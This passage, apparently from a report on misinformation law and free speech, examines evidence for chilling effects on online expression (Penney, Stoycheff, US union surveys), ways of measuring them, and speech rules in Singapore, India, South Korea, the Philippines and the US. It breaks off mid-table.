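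Openness makes errors easier to find. Meta's mistake became public because users could appeal, somebody counted the results and an outside body could publish them. The Russian centre counted only the errors that its own operators recognised. An operator who accepted a card about a true report of civilian deaths would have raised the system's recorded precision.

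## Measuring whether people fall silent

A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech because they fear a penalty or being watched. It can affect people whose own posts have never been flagged. Operators can count the automatic finds they reject, as Roskomnadzor's could, but not the posts that people decide not to write. Suppose a clerk at city hall knows about the rigged tender (b), then hears that the police have visited a colleague over a post about the mayor. If she then says nothing online, the system's error rate stays the same because there is no post to classify.

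Studies of surveillance in the United States have found signs that people fall silent. Researchers have also found that repression in Saudi Arabia and China led some people to speak or read more.

### Why someone might not post

Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) is the classic legal account of chilling effects. He argued that speakers can never be sure how a court will apply a rule, so cautious people avoid saying things the rule allows. He thought punishing lawful speech was generally a worse mistake than sparing unlawful speech, so he wanted the law to favour the speaker.

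Suppose speaking up is worth €20 to the clerk, and a wrongful flag would cost her €2,000 in lost work and legal advice.

| Situation | Chance of a wrongful flag, as she sees it | Cost of a flag | Expected cost | Does she post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, slow appeals | 2% | €2,000 | €40 | No |
| Clear rule, slow appeals | 0.5% | €2,000 | €10 | Yes |
| Vague rule, quick appeals | 2% | €200 | €4 | Yes |

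In the first row, the clerk stays silent even though she thinks a flag is very unlikely. Her decision also depends on what she believes about the system, so she won't change her mind if the supplier halves the error rate without telling anyone. Someone paid to spread the invented bribe (a) through fake accounts has much less to lose, so the same system could silence her while that person keeps posting.

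Fear of punishment does not fully explain why people fall silent. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Penney discusses two conventional theories, one based on fear of legal harm and the other on fear of harm to privacy, and proposes a third based on conformity. In his theory, people who feel watched and are unsure what is acceptable follow what they take to be the social norm. His book *Chilling Effects* (2025) develops this theory into a framework for predicting when chilling effects will occur.

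The theories suggest different remedies. If the clerk fears a legal penalty, a narrow rule and a fair appeal should reassure her. If she is conforming, she may stay silent as long as she knows somebody is monitoring posts about the mayor, whatever the rule says. She may even start praising the bridge, and a researcher who only counted posts would miss that change.

Other users can frighten people into silence too. The law professor Helen Norton points out in *Fear and Free Speech* (2025; abstract on LexBlog) that people who fear physical attack by a speaker often speak less, or differently. If the rumour about the invented bribe leads strangers to threaten the clerk who processed the tender, she may close her account. Removing those threats could increase lawful speech, and an evaluation should count that gain as well as the losses.

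### What readers avoided after June 2013

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents about the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. Penney's 2016 article *Chilling Effects* tested whether people avoided sensitive subjects on Wikipedia after these reports.

He chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor the media. He added up their page views for each of the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014. Separately, 415 internet users rated how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests moderate concern at most.

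Penney's method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × after + b₃ × months since the event

The variable "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on. The number b₂ is the sudden jump or drop, and b₃ is the change in the monthly trend.

Views immediately dropped by more than 30%. Part of that drop came from the article on Hamas, which had drawn huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and the trend went from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092. With it, the change in trend was not statistically significant, so the evidence is stronger for a sudden drop than for a lasting one.

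Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that month, so Penney needed comparison groups. Readership of the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns fell by about 26%. The size of the apparent chilling effect depends on the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Its own drop in June 2013 | Extra drop in the 30 sensitive articles |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" | 2% | 24 points |
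| All English Wikipedia articles | 15% | 11 points |
| Articles on domestic security agencies and related subjects, without two outliers | 19% | 7 points |

Penney emphasises the 11-point figure. He also notes that the drop in the domestic security group was not statistically significant, and that it shrank to 7% after he corrected for how each month's views tend to resemble the previous month's. The same correction left the sensitive articles with a drop of 25%, which would make the gap 18 points. All these comparisons suggest some chill, but their estimates of its size differ.

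The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent people to articles about terrorism, and some of the decline in June could be due to those readers losing interest. But Penney cites a study by Marthews and Tucker that found a 5% fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms after the same revelations. This second source of data makes coincidence less likely, although the bombing could have affected some searches too.

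Penney found no sign that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia, so fear of prosecution can hardly be the whole explanation, which fits his later theory. But the study measured private reading, and people may behave differently when deciding whether to accuse a mayor in public.

### A reminder that someone may be watching

An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from that of other news by randomly assigning who receives the warning. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a media researcher at Wayne State University, published one on political speech in 2016. She started from a theory called the spiral of silence, which predicts that people who think they disagree with the majority are less likely to state their views publicly, according to the university's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*.

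Stoycheff showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against Islamic State in Iraq. Some had first read a reminder that the government might be monitoring their online activity. She then asked the participants how willing they would be to respond to the post, what they thought of the airstrikes and what they believed other people thought.

Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that the effect depended on people's attitude to surveillance. Those who supported it became more willing to speak when they thought they were in the majority and less willing when they thought they were in the minority. Those who tolerated it showed the same pattern more weakly. These two groups made up most of the participants, so the people who fell silent were not mainly opponents of surveillance.

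This finding means that a count of all posts can miss a chilling effect. Suppose most people believe the city supports the mayor, and residents write 600 posts a week defending the bridge contract and 400 attacking it. If a new monitoring system changes those figures to 700 and 300, the total is still 1,000. An operator who looked only at the total would report no chill, although critical posts had fallen by a quarter.

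The experiment is limited because participants only reported what they would do about an invented post, with no friends or employer reading their response. With only 255 people divided by attitude, opinion and whether they saw the reminder, some groups must also have been small. Stoycheff tested a general warning about surveillance, and people might react more strongly to software that had already flagged a neighbour, or less strongly to software that only attached a label.

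### Union members who changed what they posted

Three American labour unions have gathered more direct testimony for a lawsuit. They are the United Auto Workers (UAW), which also represents many graduate students, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). In October 2025 they sued the US government over what they describe as a programme to monitor noncitizens' social media for disfavoured opinions and threaten people who express them with immigration penalties. The Intercept (2025) reports that the exact tools are unknown, but that the government has repeatedly said it uses artificial intelligence in the continuous vetting of visa holders.

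UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed jointly with the other two unions, describes a survey of each union's members. Only people who already knew of the monitoring answered the questions about its effects.

| Union | Respondents who changed their social media activity | Noncitizens who did |
|---|---|---|
| UAW | 471 of 770 (61.2%) | 217 of 257 (84.4%) |
| CWA | 41 of 126 (32.5%) | 4 of 9 (44.4%) |
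| AFT | 332 of 1,008 (32.9%) | 43 of 54 (79.6%) |

Of the 471 UAW members, 416 had changed how they handled criticism of the Trump administration, its staff or its policies. One student with a visa estimated that they had cut their online activity by about 75%. A CWA member with permanent residence deleted their entire X account because checking every old post would have taken too long, and also stopped teaching topics related to Palestine.

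This evidence comes from unions that are suing and need to show harm to win. Members chose whether to respond, and those affected by the monitoring had more reason to do so. The percentages also leave out people who had never heard of the monitoring. Counting the unaware AFT respondents as unaffected lowers the share affected from 32.9% to 20.1% (332 of 1,655). However, frightened visa holders might well refuse to answer a survey about political posts, which would make the percentages too low.

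A more serious problem is that the respondents were reacting to arrests as well as software. In March 2025 immigration agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident and recent Columbia University student who had taken part in pro-Palestinian protests, and the president promised more arrests. Several members mentioned such detentions when they explained why they had deleted posts. The survey cannot show how many would have deleted posts if the government had used the same tools without arresting or threatening anyone.

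Comparing noncitizens with the other UAW respondents is more informative than the overall percentage. Of the other 513 respondents, 254 (49.5%) had changed their activity. The rate was higher among noncitizens, as one would expect if the threat of deportation mattered. But the 49.5% shows that fear also spread beyond the people directly at risk. Many respondents were worried about international students they knew, so a citizen might delete a post to avoid drawing attention to a friend.

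Silence also affects readers. In the CWA survey, 48 of 223 respondents said that accounts they relied on for information had stopped or reduced posting about subjects such as the Trump administration, Palestinians or labour organising. Some of those accounts may have done so for unrelated reasons. A survey limited to people's own posts would miss this loss.

A federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit on 1 October 2026, according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions. The ruling did not settle whether the unions' account is true. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

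Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. Lim and Bradshaw (2023), in *Chilling Legislation*, found that 78 countries had passed laws against false or misleading information between 2011 and 2022, and warned of the danger to press freedom. A government that jails reporters is more likely to pass such a law, so a poor press freedom score afterwards does not show the law's effect. A better comparison would take similar countries, only some of which passed a law, and follow them all for several years before and after it passed.

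### When repression draws attention

Arrests do not always silence the people who hear about them. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, studied what happened after Saudi Arabia imprisoned well-known people for criticism online. They analysed more than 300 million tweets, along with Google searches, from 2010 to 2017. The people who had been imprisoned criticised the state less after their release, but their followers criticised it more, and some called for a change of regime. Other prominent critics also continued to criticise the state.

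The arrests had drawn attention to the prisoners and their causes. But followers of a famous dissident are an unusual group, because many already shared the dissident's views and could hide among thousands of others. The data also end in 2017. Followers who felt safe in 2015 might not have felt safe after a Saudi court sentenced a doctoral student, Salma al-Shehab, to 34 years in prison over her tweets in 2022. Courts later reduced her sentence.

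Censorship can also lead people to information they had not been looking for. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) examines China's block on Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests. Many users installed software to get round the block because they wanted their photographs back. The software also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and forbidden Wikipedia pages, and some began reading about politics there.

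Deleting a page can draw more readers to it. In 2013 France's domestic intelligence agency pressed a Wikipedia volunteer into deleting an article about a military radio station. Another user restored it, newspapers reported the story, and the obscure page briefly became one of the most-read on French Wikipedia.

In all three cases people could see what the state had done. The Instagram users lost something they used every day, and the French readers risked almost nothing by opening a page. Backlash is likely under such conditions, especially if the target is already famous. Silence is more likely when the penalty is personal and severe, the limits are unclear, and critics are easy to identify. The visa holders in the unions' surveys faced most of these conditions. Citizens had less to lose, and some told the UAW and the AFT that the monitoring had made them more active in their union.

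Quietly reducing a post's reach may produce neither response at first, because the author does not know it has happened. If users later suspect hidden penalties, they may avoid subjects that the system never penalised.

Backlash does not make up for silence. If police visited a city clerk's colleague, 1,000 strangers might respond by posting jokes about the mayor while the clerk kept the tender documents to herself. Total criticism would rise, but the city would lose the best evidence of what went wrong.

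### Estimating the effect of a new system

Suppose a platform introduces a system for flagging posts about local officials in some cities but not in others. Critical posts fall from 1,000 to 800 a week among users in cities with the system, and from 1,000 to 950 in comparable cities without it.

effect = (800 − 1,000) − (950 − 1,000) = −200 + 50 = −150

The system's estimated effect is 150 fewer posts a week. Without it, the exposed users' output would presumably have fallen to 950 posts a week, in line with the comparison group, so they wrote about 16% less than expected. Reporting the full fall of 200 would attribute to the system the loss of 50 posts that people would probably have stopped writing anyway.

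This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the launch. An auditor can check whether they moved together in the months before it. If their changes often differed by 150 in ordinary weeks, the result may be due to chance. An election in the exposed cities would also spoil the comparison.

The best safeguard is to choose at random which cities get the system first. A dozen or more cities in each group would be far better than one, because with only one, a single scandal could decide the result. News of the system may still reach the comparison cities and make people there more cautious, which would make the estimated effect too small. Penney faced an extreme version of this problem, since the surveillance revealed in 2013 could affect almost anyone online.

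The auditor should list the users before the launch and keep everyone on the list, so that someone who closes an account counts as writing no posts. If the auditor looks only at active accounts, the most frightened people drop out of the data. The auditor should also count posts about football or the weather. If those fall as sharply as posts about the mayor, people may simply be leaving the platform.

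One measurement is not enough, because some researchers expect people to get used to surveillance and return to their old habits. Other people may react only after the first well-known penalty. Following the same users for a year would help distinguish a temporary change from a lasting one.

### Deleted posts and posts never written

The 150 missing posts may include both posts that the platform removed and posts that people never wrote. Suppose the 800 posts are those still visible at the end of the week, and the platform has removed another 60. People in the exposed cities then wrote 860. If the platform removed nothing in the comparison cities, removals account for 60 of the 150 missing posts, and people never wrote the other 90.

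A platform can restore the 60 removed posts if it finds that it made a mistake, but the 90 unwritten posts have no text to restore and no author who can appeal. Raising the system's threshold would directly reduce removals, but people would write the posts they had held back only if they noticed the change and believed it.

Users also delete their own old posts, which can hide a chilling effect when data is collected late. Suppose frightened users delete 100 of the 1,000 posts they wrote in the week before the launch. A researcher who arrives a month later finds only 900, so the fall to 800 looks like 100 posts instead of 200. After subtracting the 50 lost in the comparison cities, the estimated effect is 50 posts instead of 150. Researchers can avoid this by saving posts as they appear, as King and colleagues did in China.

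The unions' surveys counted removing posts and refraining from posting separately. In the UAW survey, 178 people had removed posts and 384 had refrained from posting at least once. The two groups can overlap, so adding the figures could count some people twice. Refraining was the more common response, and a count of deletions alone would have missed it.

Surveys can explain why people are posting less, which post counts cannot do, but Penney quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove on a problem with them. If people's word is accepted as proof, anyone can establish a chilling effect by claiming one. Yet it is often impractical to demand hard evidence, because nobody can know what a person would otherwise have said.

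A list experiment makes it easier for frightened people to answer honestly. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I decided not to post a criticism of the mayor". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% of the second group held back a criticism, though nobody had to admit it individually. The method needs large samples. Running it in cities with and without the system would show whether the system had raised the figure.

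### What kind of speech disappeared

The number of posts can fall without a chilling effect. If people stop making up claims about bribes because they expect someone to check, the system has worked as intended. The auditor therefore needs to have a random sample of posts from before and after the launch sorted by people who do not know which city or period each post came from.

Suppose the platform in the example removed nothing, so that all 150 missing posts are ones that nobody wrote. The weekly figures might look like this:

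| Kind of post | Exposed cities, before and after | Comparison cities, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 → 40 | 100 → 95 | −55 |
| True reports | 200 → 170 | 200 → 190 | −20 |
| Unverified claims | 200 → 140 | 200 → 190 | −50 |
| Opinions, satire and questions | 500 → 450 | 500 → 475 | −25 |
| Total | 1,000 → 800 | 1,000 → 950 | −150 |

Of the missing posts, 45 are true reports, opinions, satire or questions, which is a clear loss of legitimate criticism. A change in the first row alone would not have been evidence of a chill. An operator who reported only that false claims had fallen by more than half would be accurate but would omit most of the effect.

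The 50 missing unverified claims are harder to judge. Some would have turned out to be false, and people may have been right not to post them. Others would have proved true, like the story about the mayor's brother (c). The auditor can check what share of the posted unverified claims proved true, but the share may be different for the missing ones. People who work at city hall have the most to lose by posting and are also the most likely to know who owns the firm.

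## What the law allows a state to suppress

In Singapore, the authorities could act against the clerk's post about the tender if a minister decided that it contained a false statement of fact and that acting would serve the public interest. Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019) defines that interest to include preventing "a diminution of public confidence" in the way the government, or any part of it, does its work. The Act therefore explicitly allows action to protect public trust, but unlike Chief Justice Holt's rule of 1704, it applies only to falsehoods.

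The Act defines falsehood fairly broadly. A statement of fact is anything a reasonable person would take as a representation of fact, and it counts as false if it is false or misleading, "whether wholly or in part", on its own or in context. The harsh opinion (d) falls outside that definition. The report of the rigged tender (b) should too, because it is true. But if its author had left out that two other firms put in bids, a minister might call the post misleading.

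### From a minister's finding to a court

An order goes through these steps:

1. A minister finds that someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore, and that it is in the public interest to act.
2. The minister instructs a government office to issue the order. A correction direction makes the author attach a notice that the statement is false. A stop-communication direction makes the author take it down.
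3. An author who objects must first ask a minister to change or cancel the order.
4. If the minister refuses, the author may appeal to the High Court. The order stays in force during the appeal.

An individual who ignores an order risks a fine of up to S$20,000 and up to a year in prison. A separate offence, which applies only if the author knew or had reason to believe the statement was false, carries up to five years in prison.

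According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021), the High Court can cancel an order on only three grounds: the author did not communicate the statement in Singapore, the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or it is technically impossible to comply. An author can't win an appeal by showing that the statement was no threat to public confidence. The minister alone judges the public interest, according to Singapore Courts' summary of the ruling, *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* (the Act's usual abbreviation).

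### A rising proportion

The 2021 ruling decided two appeals. One came from the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, which had written of "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched". PMETs are professionals, managers, executives and technicians. The Minister for Manpower read this as a claim that the number of PMETs losing their jobs was rising. The party had to post a notice saying there was no rising trend.

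Professionals can make up a growing proportion of the people who lose their jobs even when fewer professionals lose their jobs. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs one year, 600 of them professionals, and 800 lose their jobs the next year, 560 of them professionals. The number of professionals has fallen by 40, but their share has risen from 60% to 70%. The party argued that it had meant this kind of share. The first judge agreed that the minister's reading ignored the word "proportion", but upheld the order on a third reading. On that reading, the claim was about the share of all professionals who had lost their jobs, and official figures showed that this share was falling.

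The Court of Appeal went back to the minister's reading. It held that an order can stand if an appreciable part of the audience would reasonably read the post in a way that makes it false, even if another reasonable reading makes it true. The judges reasoned that Parliament wanted ministers to be able to respond quickly. That is a fair account of the Act's purpose, but under this test writers have to guard against every reasonable misreading of a statistic.

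The party did win one point. It had posted a graph of falling "local" employment, and the minister took "local" to include permanent residents. The judges thought readers would take the word to mean only citizens, and cancelled that part of the order in October 2021. By then almost 22 months had passed since the minister made the order, and Singapore had held a general election.

The other appeal came from The Online Citizen, a news site. In January 2020 it reported a Malaysian group's allegation that Singapore's prison officers had instructions to kick a prisoner's neck if the rope broke during a hanging. The site attributed the claim to the group, noted that the group relied on an unnamed former officer, and said it had asked the ministry for comment. Six days later it received an order to post a correction by eight the next morning. A prison official swore that no such procedure existed.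 The site argued that its report was accurate because the group had made the allegation. The judges held that the site had still communicated the allegation and had offered no evidence that it was true.

A local paper that attributed the story about the mayor's brother (c) to an opposition councillor would be in the same position if city hall had a minister's powers. The paper would need evidence, most of which would be in the files of city hall and the firm.

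Two High Court judges had disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. One put it on the minister, partly because a minister usually has more information and money than the author, and the other put it on the author. The Court of Appeal also put it on the author, because courts presume that officials act lawfully and because it wanted to discourage baseless challenges. But it kept the burden light. The author must show a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to raise a reasonable suspicion that the order is wrong, and then the minister has to answer it. The writer of (b) could do this with the tender documents, but the writer of (c) might have only a friend at city hall who is too frightened to testify.

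Singapore's constitution lets Parliament limit speech to protect public order, and the party argued that this did not cover protecting public confidence in the government. The judges replied that falsehoods can threaten public order by undermining trust in the government and in elections. They also held that a correction direction does not restrict speech, since authors can leave their posts up and add that they dispute the notice.

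### Who receives the orders

That last point is also the government's main defence, and official figures support it. POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) records 146 correction directions since 2019 and no stop-communication directions. Officials also made 39 orders telling platforms to attach a notice to a post, and five for notices to a wider public. They never ordered a platform to disable an individual falsehood, though they made eight orders cutting off access to whole pages or sites.

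Readers of a corrected post can compare the claim with the reply. In *Five years of Pofma* (Goh, 2024), law professor Eugene Tan says the correction direction works as a legal right of reply. The comparison is only partly apt, because a newspaper that prints a minister's reply does not have to declare its own article false.

Goh's count for The Straits Times covers 163 orders up to June 2024. Three recipients received 60 of them, or 37%: Alex Tan, who ran the critical States Times Review (27), The Online Citizen and its successor (21), and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, an opposition party leader (12). COVID-19 was the most common subject, with 44 orders, and 11 orders concerned a controversy over two ministers who rented state-owned bungalows. During the 2020 election campaign, senior civil servants issued 20 correction directions to authors in the ministers' place. Carol Soon, a researcher who had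 given evidence to Parliament before it passed the law, told Goh that officials generally act against prominent political figures and activists.

Unequal numbers alone do not prove bias, as with Twitter's suspensions in the United States. But the public-confidence ground would produce some imbalance even if ministers applied it honestly, because it does not cover invented stories that flatter the government. To correct one of those, a minister would need another of the Act's grounds, such as influence on an election.

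Corrections also become more burdensome with repetition. In April 2026 Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told Parliament that The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages had received 25 correction directions in six years. The government had twice designated the site's pages as "declared online locations", which must warn readers and may not make money. In March 2026 the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026) announced an order over the site's claims about the Attorney-General's appointment, and the order also required a printed notice in The Straits Times. MDDI argued that falsehoods spread into offline conversation, so a notice on the original page misses some of the people who have heard them.

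Singapore's government can require platforms to issue a correction notice when an author refuses to. After the activist Kokila Annamalai ignored a correction direction in October 2024, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Minister for Home Affairs Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted Correction Direction* (2024) required Meta and X to alert everyone who had seen her posts.

Drafters elsewhere have used the same ground. Apdigh's *Vague "Public Interest" Enables Speech Suppression* criticises a 2025 misinformation bill that would let a body appointed by the president take enforcement action to prevent a "diminution of public confidence" in government institutions. Apdigh objects that almost any criticism of a government's performance could meet that description.

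### India's fact-check unit

In April 2023, India's government amended its rules so that internet companies had to make reasonable efforts to keep certain information about "any business of the Central Government" off their services. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, this covered anything the government's own fact-check unit had identified as "fake, false, or misleading". A company that left such a post up risked losing its safe harbour, the legal protection that stops people suing it over what its users write. The rule set no penalty for the author and, on its face, applied whether or not the post did any harm.

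The Indian government argued in an affidavit that misleading posts do harm by weakening public trust in democratic institutions and creating doubts about the "actions and intentions" of an elected government (quoted in Organiser, *False information impacts electoral democracy, Govt of India opposes Kunal Kamra’s PIL*, 2023).

Kunal Kamra, a political comedian, challenged the rule together with the Editors Guild and other media bodies. In January 2024, two Bombay High Court judges disagreed with each other on every point. That March, the Supreme Court suspended the unit a day after the government appointed it. A third High Court judge, Atul Chandurkar, then sided against the rule, and the High Court struck it down in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India & Connected matters* (2024).

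Vagueness was one reason, as nobody had defined "fake", "false" or "misleading". The words "knowingly and intentionally", which appear elsewhere in the rule, did not apply to posts about the government, so the rule covered honest mistakes too. Justice Neela Gokhale, who would have upheld the rule, thought the three undefined words had their ordinary meanings. Verdictum reports that she also considered satire and critical opinion safe, however harsh, as long as the content was not fake or known to be false or misleading.

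Chandurkar's second reason was that the government would be judging its own case. The government replied that its unit's decisions were not final, because anyone could still go to court. Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* reports that Chandurkar did not consider this an adequate safeguard. The unit did not have to hear the author or give reasons, as Justice Gautam Patel, the other judge who rejected the rule, had noted. A court would therefore have had little to review, which helps to explain Chandurkar's view. In Singapore, by contrast, a minister must at least state the grounds for calling something false.

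The third reason was the rule's chilling effect on companies. A platform earns almost nothing from one post about a ministry and could lose its legal protection by keeping it, so it has a strong incentive to delete the post without checking whether the unit was right. In the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024), which contains Chandurkar's full opinion, the government argued that a company could add a disclaimer instead, and that there was no evidence of a chilling effect because the rule had never operated. The government was right about the evidence, as the court was predicting how companies would behave from what they stood to lose.

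The objection about judging one's own cause would be the hardest of these to fix by redrafting. Parliament could define "misleading" and require proof of intent, but a unit that answers to the government would still decide whether the government's critics were telling the truth. Chandurkar also saw no reason to police a claim online when a newspaper could print the same words. Gokhale's answer that posts travel further has some force. It explains why a government might want to act faster online, but not why its own officials should decide what is false.

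The government appealed. Bawa (2026), in *'Important Issue': Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*, reports that in March 2026 the Supreme Court took the case but refused to revive the rule in the meantime. The chief justice said that fake news can damage the reputation of institutions and called for clearly defined guidelines. The Wire reports that the government answered "when we see it, we know it is fake" when Kamra and the editors asked who would decide what is fake.

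Officials in India can also use a portal called Sahyog to send platforms takedown notices for content they consider unlawful. Dureja reports in *1 takedown order every 68 seconds* that Instagram, Facebook and YouTube received nearly 195,000 blocking orders between March and July 2026. In the year to October 2025, officials sent 2,312 orders through the portal, to 19 platforms. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of order, and neither shows how many of the posts criticised the government.

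Challenges to the portal have stalled. According to The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*, the Supreme Court halted X's case in July while it considered a government request to hear all such cases itself, alongside the fact-check appeal. In September the Bombay High Court put off Kamra's challenge without setting a new date, Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*. Also in September, however, the Supreme Court rejected a petition to remove "anti-government" and "anti-judiciary" posts, Jain (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Rejects PIL To Remove "Anti-Government" & "Anti-Judiciary" Social Media Content*.

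### Damages in South Korea, an old offence in the Philippines

South Korea relies more on courts. Its revised network act, in force since July 2026, covers information that is wholly or partly false, or altered so that people mistake it for fact. Courts can order news organisations and large online channels to pay up to five times the proven loss if they spread such material intending to cause harm or make an improper gain. The media regulator can also impose fines of up to 1 billion won on those who keep spreading claims that a court has already found false.

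The governing party defended the law as a response to disinformation that stirs up hatred and division. Journalists' groups feared that politicians and large companies would use the threat of multiplied damages to stop reporters' investigations. The law is much narrower than the Indian rule, because a judge decides and the claimant has to show bad intent. A small newsroom might still drop a true story about a mayor if it could not afford to defend a lawsuit.

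Truth has not always been a complete defence in South Korea either. In 2021 its Constitutional Court upheld, by five votes to four, a law under which a true statement can be criminal defamation unless it serves only the public interest. The clerk who published the tender documents would have had a good defence, but if she also had a grudge against the mayor, a prosecutor could have argued that she was not acting only in the public interest.

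The Philippine penal code has long made it an offence, punishable by up to six months in jail, to publish false news that may endanger public order or "cause damage to the interest or credit of the State". The second phrase comes close to making damage to trust a criterion for the offence. In 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill against false information, which needs Senate approval to become law. Supporters of new legislation point to paid networks of fake accounts, which the existing offence, written for printers, doesn't fit well. Opponents fear that officials would use new legislation against reporters.

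### The human-rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, provides a common standard for comparing these rules. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information, and allows a state to restrict that freedom only if the restriction passes three tests. India, South Korea, the Philippines and the United States have joined the treaty, but Singapore has not.

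- **Legality.** A law must set out the restriction precisely enough for people to know what they may say, and must not give officials unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- **Necessity.** The restriction must be needed for that aim and in proportion to it, and the state should choose the least intrusive means that would work.

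Public confidence in the government is not on the list of aims, so a state that wants to protect it has to argue that losing it threatens something that is, as Singapore's judges did with public order. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, made this harder in 2011, when it said in General Comment 34 that a state must show a "direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". A false report during a flood that a dam has burst has such a connection to people's safety. A claim that might make residents trust the mayor less does not, even if the loss of trust might lead some of them to ignore an evacuation order next year.

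The committee also said that even heads of state are legitimately open to criticism, that an insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty, and that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army. In its view, defamation laws should allow a defence of truth and should not apply to opinions that nobody can verify. States should avoid punishing false statements about public figures made in error but without malice, and prison is never an appropriate penalty for defamation. These comments carry weight as an interpretation of the treaty, but the committee can't force a government to follow them.

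A state may still act against harmful falsehoods. *Regulatory Responses to 'Fake News' and Freedom of Expression*, an article in the Human Rights Law Review, weighs the social harm that a rule removes against its chilling effect on the useful flow of information. A correction usually does better than a deletion on this test, which counts in favour of Singapore's Act. The Act does worse on legality, because the terms "misleading in part" and "public confidence" give the minister wide discretion.

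### Falsehood in American law

American courts protect some false statements about officials. In 1960 supporters of Martin Luther King placed an advertisement in The New York Times that criticised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, and contained several small errors. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner responsible for the police, sued although the advertisement did not name him, and a jury awarded him $500,000.

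The US Supreme Court overturned a libel award in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that an official can win damages for a false statement about his official conduct only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The justices reasoned that people make mistakes in any free debate, and that critics who had to guarantee every fact would keep quiet even about things they believed and could probably prove. They also refused to let an official treat criticism of a government body as a libel on himself.

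Under the rule, a mayor whom a careless blogger wrongly accuses of bribery may have no remedy, and neither will readers who believe the story. Justice Clarence Thomas has called on the Supreme Court to reconsider the rule, partly for this reason.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim a military medal. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a local water board in California, had knowingly lied about holding the Medal of Honor. The vote was six to three. No majority agreed on the reasoning, but all six justices rejected the idea that the government may punish a statement just because it is false. Fraud, perjury and defamation remain punishable because each involves a further injury. The leading opinion also suggested a public database of real medal winners as a milder remedy. In 2013, Congress passed a narrower law against lying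 about medals to obtain money or some other benefit.

### When officials ask a platform to act

Officials can also get a post removed by asking the platform, without using any law. Full Fact (2022) calls it "censorship-by-proxy" when a government presses internet companies to restrict content that Parliament would not restrict. Such requests are hard to judge because officials have free speech too. A health agency may tell Facebook that a post is wrong, just as a mayor may ring a newspaper to complain. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade a company, but may not coerce it into punishing or suppressing somebody's speech by threatening official action.

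A month later the court had the chance to apply that limit to social media in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The court ruled against them by six votes to three without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The users had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions on their posts, or that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. The dissenting justices thought that one user had shown enough, and that the court was leaving a serious threat to free speech unexamined.

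The majority's argument was reasonable, since platforms had begun removing such posts before some of the contacts. But the ruling makes it hard for an ordinary user to challenge government pressure on a platform, because if the platform hides the story about the mayor's brother after a call from city hall, only city hall and the platform know about the call.

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order forbidding federal officials to help suppress Americans' lawful speech. In October his attorney general, Pam Bondi, said that Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app on which people reported sightings of immigration agents, after the Justice Department demanded it. She argued that the app put agents in danger. Its developer sued in December, claiming that the government had coerced Apple. Bondi's public statement gives him evidence linking an official's demand to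 a particular removal, which the users in *Murthy* lacked.

### The three tests and the four posts

Suppose the city wants to remove all four posts about the mayor under a clear law that bans knowingly false accusations and allows truth as a defence.

| Post | Does the law cover it? | Does removal have a legitimate aim? | Is removal necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Invented bribe | Yes | Yes, the mayor's reputation | Perhaps, if a correction would not be enough |
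| (b) Rigged tender | No, it is true | No, only to hide what the administration did | No |
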